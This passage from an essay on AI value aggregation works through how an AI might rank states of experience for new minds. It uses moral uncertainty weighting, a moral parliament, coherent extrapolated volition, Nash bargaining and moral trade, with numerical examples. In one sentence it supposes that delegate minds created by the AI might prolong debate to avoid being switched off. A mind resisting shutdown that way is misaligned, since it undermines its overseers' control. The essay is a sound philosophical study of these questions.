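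Suppose the AI gives Ruth's view a 60% chance of being correct and Omar's a 40% chance. Ruth values ecstasy at 10 and contentment at 7, while Omar values ecstasy at 2 and contentment at 6.

Ecstasy: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

Contentment: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

Ecstasy wins narrowly. The method considers how much is at stake under each view, unlike a simple vote, so a less probable view can win if more is at stake under it.

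But the numbers only make sense if a point on Ruth's view is worth the same as a point on Omar's. If we double Omar's numbers, he still ranks everything the same way, but contentment wins by 9.0 to 7.6. This is the earlier problem of comparing units, with moral views in place of people. Giving both views an equal range would settle the units, but with only two options the more probable view would then always win, regardless of how much was at stake.

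Extreme views can also dominate the ranking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a third view is correct, and on that view ecstasy is 1,000 points worse than contentment. That takes 10 points off ecstasy's advantage, which was only 0.2, so the AI would rank contentment higher because of a view it thinks is almost certainly wrong. MacAskill and his colleagues' method also needs a probability for each view, and for basic values these probabilities are at least as hard to justify as the reliability of an arbiter.

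Nick Bostrom proposed a *moral parliament* in 2009 to avoid some of these comparisons. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so Ruth's would have 60 and Omar's 40. The delegates debate, bargain and vote. If Omar's delegates care most about one decision and Ruth's about another, each group can give way on the one it cares about less. This requires no common unit, because each delegate judges gains and losses only by its own view.

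A bloc of 60 out of 100 delegates could win every vote, so it would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom suggested that the delegates should act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins. The 60 would then expect to lose 40% of the time unless they made concessions, which would give them a reason to bargain.

The parliament still needs probabilities to allocate the seats, and somebody has to choose its rules, which brings back the regress. If three views held equal numbers of seats, the delegates' votes could form a circle, just as people's votes can. If the AI created actual minds to serve as delegates, they might have interests of their own, such as prolonging the debate to avoid being switched off.

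Delegates also need something to trade before they can bargain. A parliament that makes many decisions gives them plenty of opportunities. But if the only question is whether the new minds should have ecstasy or contentment, Ruth's delegates gain nothing by giving way, and they win by 60 to 40.

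## Acting when the ranking stays incomplete

An AI could try every method described so far and still be unable to justify ranking ecstasy, absorbed work or contentment first. It would then have to act on whatever part of the ranking it could defend, or find a policy that doesn't need a complete ranking.

### What all nine people agree about

An AI that acts only on unanimous judgements has a *partial ranking* that puts agony below the other three states but leaves those three unordered. This is still enough to rule out some actions.

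The AI must not choose agony if it can produce anything else on the list. Nor may it put some of the new minds in agony and the rest in another state, because all nine people would rather have those minds in contentment. Unanimity also rules out some risks. Suppose everyone puts agony at −1, and a method of producing ecstasy has a chance p of producing agony instead. The four people who love ecstasy value this method at

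(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Four of the nine people value contentment at 0.1, so they prefer it if p, the risk of agony, is above 45%. The other five prefer contentment whatever the risk. If the four dread agony more and value it at −9, all nine prefer contentment once the risk is above 9%.

Moral theories may share more common ground than this. In HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), the philosopher David Pearce asks whether three kinds of utilitarian could agree to create no more experience below "hedonic zero", the point where experience turns from pleasant to unpleasant. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, would then have no objection. Most preference utilitarians would accept people becoming much happier if it happened safely. Classical utilitarians would want to fill the surrounding space with bliss, and most of the others wouldn't mind.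 Pearce wonders whether this is too optimistic.

His policy would allow both ecstasy and contentment but doesn't help the AI choose between them. It might exclude absorbed work, depending on whether the strain is ever unpleasant and whether the limit applies to each moment or to the experience as a whole.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

People might agree about more if they understood more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

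The AI looks for agreement among people's wishes, and it considers how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but he doesn't think it should fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis.

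In the running example, a ban on agony would pass easily. Putting every new mind in ecstasy would take much more agreement, but five of the nine people rank ecstasy last.

When people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open. If it can't predict their wishes well enough to act at all, it should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of people who agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

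Leaving pizza alone works because people can choose their own toppings. Minds that don't exist yet can't choose their own state, so if the AI leaves the matter alone, there will be no new minds. In another Arbital example, closer to the running case, two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. You would look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you would find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. Contentment comes closest to a juice nobody minds, since nobody ranks it last, but the four people who love ecstasy put it only 0.1 above their worst state.

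Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decides that his rules about agreement describe a nice place to live but may not belong in the AI's initial program. If the AI always had to seek compromise, removing that requirement would itself take a compromise, which could make his first attempt almost impossible to replace. The initial program is meant to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a quite different way of ranking experiences or no such AI at all.

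The proposal depends on people's wishes converging, and they may not. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to the future. People with very different values agree about health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. With better technology, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences would want to build increasingly different lives. The first might favour uniform bliss with hardly any preferences. Forethought compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

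Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. If there are no objective facts about value, Forethought sees no reason to expect them to. If there are such facts, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but they may not want to act on those beliefs.

People could also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm the people who chose it. This is a serious problem for the running case because the new minds have no vote.

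Arbital suggests a check by the people who helped to build the AI. The AI would work out what they would want after reflection and let them accept or reject humanity's plan, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would work out again what humanity would want, this time leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare given unchecked power. If the builders rejected the new plan as well, the AI would shut down. This gives a small group a veto, but that is much less dangerous than letting them write the plan.

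Yudkowsky rejects the simpler solution of writing a list of rights into the AI, because he expects that he would get at least three out of ten wrong. A ban on agony seems safer than most rights, because the nine people already agree on it.

### Dividing the new minds

So far in the running case, the AI has had to give every new mind the same state. If it may instead divide the minds among different states, it has to decide how many to put in each, but it can do so without deciding which state is best.

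Let e, a and c be the shares of minds in ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment. Assume that people value a division as they would value a gamble with the same odds. The utilities are then

each of the four: u₁ = e + 0.1c

each of the three: u₂ = a + 0.2c

each of the two: u₃ = 0.45a + c

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems like this in 1950. It starts from the *fallback*, which is what happens if people fail to agree. *Nash bargaining* chooses the option that makes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback as large as possible. If the fallback is worth 0 to all nine people, the AI should maximise

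u₁⁴ × u₂³ × u₃²

The search for a common unit turned up a fact that makes this easy to solve. For every division of the minds among these three states,

u₁ + 0.654u₂ + 0.769u₃ = 1

The AI is therefore splitting a fixed total of 1 into three parts. The product is largest when the parts are proportional to the number of people in each group, 4 to 3 to 2. The first part, u₁, is therefore 4/9, or 0.444. The second part, 0.654u₂, is 3/9, which makes u₂ 0.510. The third part, 0.769u₃, is 2/9, which makes u₃ 0.289.

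To find the shares, we put a = 0.510 − 0.2c into the equation for u₃:

0.45 × (0.510 − 0.2c) + c = 0.289

This gives c = 0.065, a = 0.497 and e = 0.438, so the AI should put 6.5% of the minds in contentment, 49.7% in absorbed work and 43.8% in ecstasy.

Contentment gets a small share because the two people who prefer it also rate absorbed work at 0.45. Giving a mind absorbed work partly satisfies them and fully satisfies three others. The equal-range total for this division is 3.89, slightly less than the 4.0 for giving every mind ecstasy, but nobody scores 0.

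Nash bargaining is especially useful to an AI that can't compare people's gains, because the result doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utilities. If we multiply the last two people's utilities by ten, the product becomes 100 times as large for every division, so the same division still has the largest product. The choice of zero does matter, because each person's utility has to be zero at the fallback.

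### What happens if they don't agree

A fallback of 0 makes sense if disagreement results in no new minds being created, and if each person considers that outcome exactly as bad as giving every mind the state that person ranks last. Other fallbacks give very different results.

| If they don't agree | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new minds, worth 0 to everyone | 43.8% | 49.7% | 6.5% |
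| The four put a quarter of the minds in ecstasy, and nobody creates the rest | 57.8% | 37.3% | 4.9% |
| Each person decides for a ninth of the minds | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Every mind is in agony, worth −1 to everyone | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| A catastrophe, worth −40 to everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the four people might own enough computers to create a quarter of the minds themselves. They get ecstasy for that quarter, and bargaining divides the rest as in the first row. So people who would have more power if the talks failed also get more from the agreement.

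In the third row, bargaining changes nothing. Any other division that helped one of the nine would hurt another, so somebody would refuse it.

When the fallback is extremely bad for everyone, as in the last row, small gains change the product almost exactly as they would change the sum. Ecstasy has the highest equal-range total, so it gets everything once the fallback is below −39. An AI that proposed Nash bargaining as an alternative to adding utilities could therefore reach the same result as adding them.

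A few hostile people can exploit an arrangement similar to the fallback that looks fairest, which is letting each person decide for a ninth of the minds. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) discusses a moral parliament whose delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote. A few fanatics want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Everyone else is so afraid of the small chance that the fanatics will win the lottery that they agree to a lesser punishment to avoid it.

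Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. He supposes that 1% of people want hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the lottery picked one person to decide everything, the other 99% could expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources for anything harmless, which would be worth 0 to them.

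Without the lottery, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly oppress 49% of the population without harm or risk to themselves. A majority with a powerful AI might be able to do so.

Cederborg would instead limit which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about another person only if the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. If the AI extended this rule to the new minds, it could ignore anyone's wish for them to suffer. But it couldn't rely on the new minds' approval, because it could build them to approve of anything.

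Another proposal is to calculate the fallback through an extra round of bargaining. In the first round, the fallback is that everyone dies, and the AI treats each person as if everybody else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like them. Dorothy, who can't bear anyone building domino towers, bargains as if Chris had none, so she has no reason to interfere with him and he gets his towers. The AI then works out how good this outcome really is for each of them, including how much Dorothy minds the towers, and uses those values as the fallback for a second round, in which all their preferences count. Dorothy can still ask Chris to give up his towers, but she has to offer him something he wants more.

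This takes away much of the power of people who want to hurt others, because the AI treats their wish as already satisfied in the first round. In the running case, the first round leaves the nine people's preferences unchanged, because they disagree about new minds, not about one another's experiences. The result then depends on how bad each of them thinks it would be for everyone to die.

### Trades between moral views

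People who care about different things can often do better than an even split through *moral trade*. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about littering. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good society and utilitarians who want as many happy minds as possible could each get nearly everything they want if the first group had the Milky Way and the second had all the other galaxies within reach.

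The nine people can't make a trade like this with the three states they have. They would need what Forethought calls a *hybrid good*, something that people with different views value for different reasons. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create minds that have both.

Suppose the AI invented a joyful kind of absorption that all nine people rated 0.6. They would all prefer it to the first division in the table, which gives none of them more than 0.51. The joy would have to be milder than ecstasy, which leaves room for little else.

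Hybrids are harder to find when each person wants more and more of something very specific. If one person thinks that twice as many ecstatic minds are twice as good, and another thinks the same about contented minds, every mind of one kind is a loss to the person who prefers the other. Views that seem similar can also be hard to reconcile. In Forethought's example, two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

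Satisfying people whose demands are limited takes far fewer resources. If the two who prefer contentment only wanted a million contented minds to exist, the AI could create them and leave nearly all its resources for the others. Forethought recommends giving such views the small share of resources needed to satisfy them. But it also warns that timing matters, because people who are poor may accept a deal that gives them a comfortable life, but once they are very rich they may want as much as they can get of something else.

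Threats can destroy the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Forethought argues that using even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could wipe out most of the future's value, on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones.

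If everyone could prevent such threats, Forethought expects compromise to produce a future close to the best achievable according to most views. It would probably still fall far short according to views on which more is always better. An AI that encouraged trade would therefore need to forbid threats first, and people who gain from making them might not agree to that.

### Waiting for more evidence

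The AI could also postpone the decision. The argument for this is that it can still create new minds later, but it can't undo having created them. It could switch them off or move them to another state, but they might object, and ending their lives could be wrong even if they didn't.

In his essay, Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI shouldn't begin by giving each person control of their own world, because humanity could move to that arrangement later from a shared system but couldn't move back. Yampolskiy's suggestion of giving everybody a private universe might therefore be a bad first step, even if it would be a reasonable final choice.

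While it waits, the AI could create a small number of minds in each state. This would show whether ecstasy stays equally strong for years or turns into agitation, which Ruth and Omar disagreed about. It wouldn't show which state is better if each mind endorsed its own. The AI could try to make the trial reversible by letting every mind leave its state, but a mind in ecstasy might be unable to think about leaving, and a mind that stayed aware of the alternatives might not be in the same ecstasy.

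How much value waiting loses depends on how long the new minds could last. Suppose they could exist until a billion years from now, and choosing wrongly would lose a tenth of the value. Waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of the value. That is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of choosing correctly by more than one in 100,000, because a tenth of that is a millionth. But if the minds could exist only for the next thousand years, waiting a hundred years would lose a tenth of the value, as much as choosing wrongly.

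The calculation assumes that nothing else goes wrong while the AI waits. A less patient AI could act first, or people could lose the ability to create the minds. The calculation also assumes that delaying the creation of happy minds is a loss, which many people deny because nobody yet exists who could miss out. Existing people can miss out, but the AI can relieve agony now, since everyone agrees about that, and postpone only the choice between ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment.

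More time may not bring agreement either. If Forethought is right about reflection, the nine people could disagree more in a thousand years than they do today.

The main objection to waiting is that it isn't neutral. Yudkowsky says of his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Creating no minds for now is also a decision, and for as long as the AI waits, it favors people who think no minds should ever be created over people who think the universe should be full of happy ones.

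A temporary delay leaves more options open than creating billions of minds does, so it is arguably less presumptuous. This is a good reason to wait a while, but a delay that never ends is the same as deciding against the minds. The AI therefore needs to set a deadline and say what it will do if people still disagree by then. That default will affect how people bargain. For example, if the AI announces that it will choose the state with the most first choices, the four people who love ecstasy can refuse every offer and wait for the deadline.
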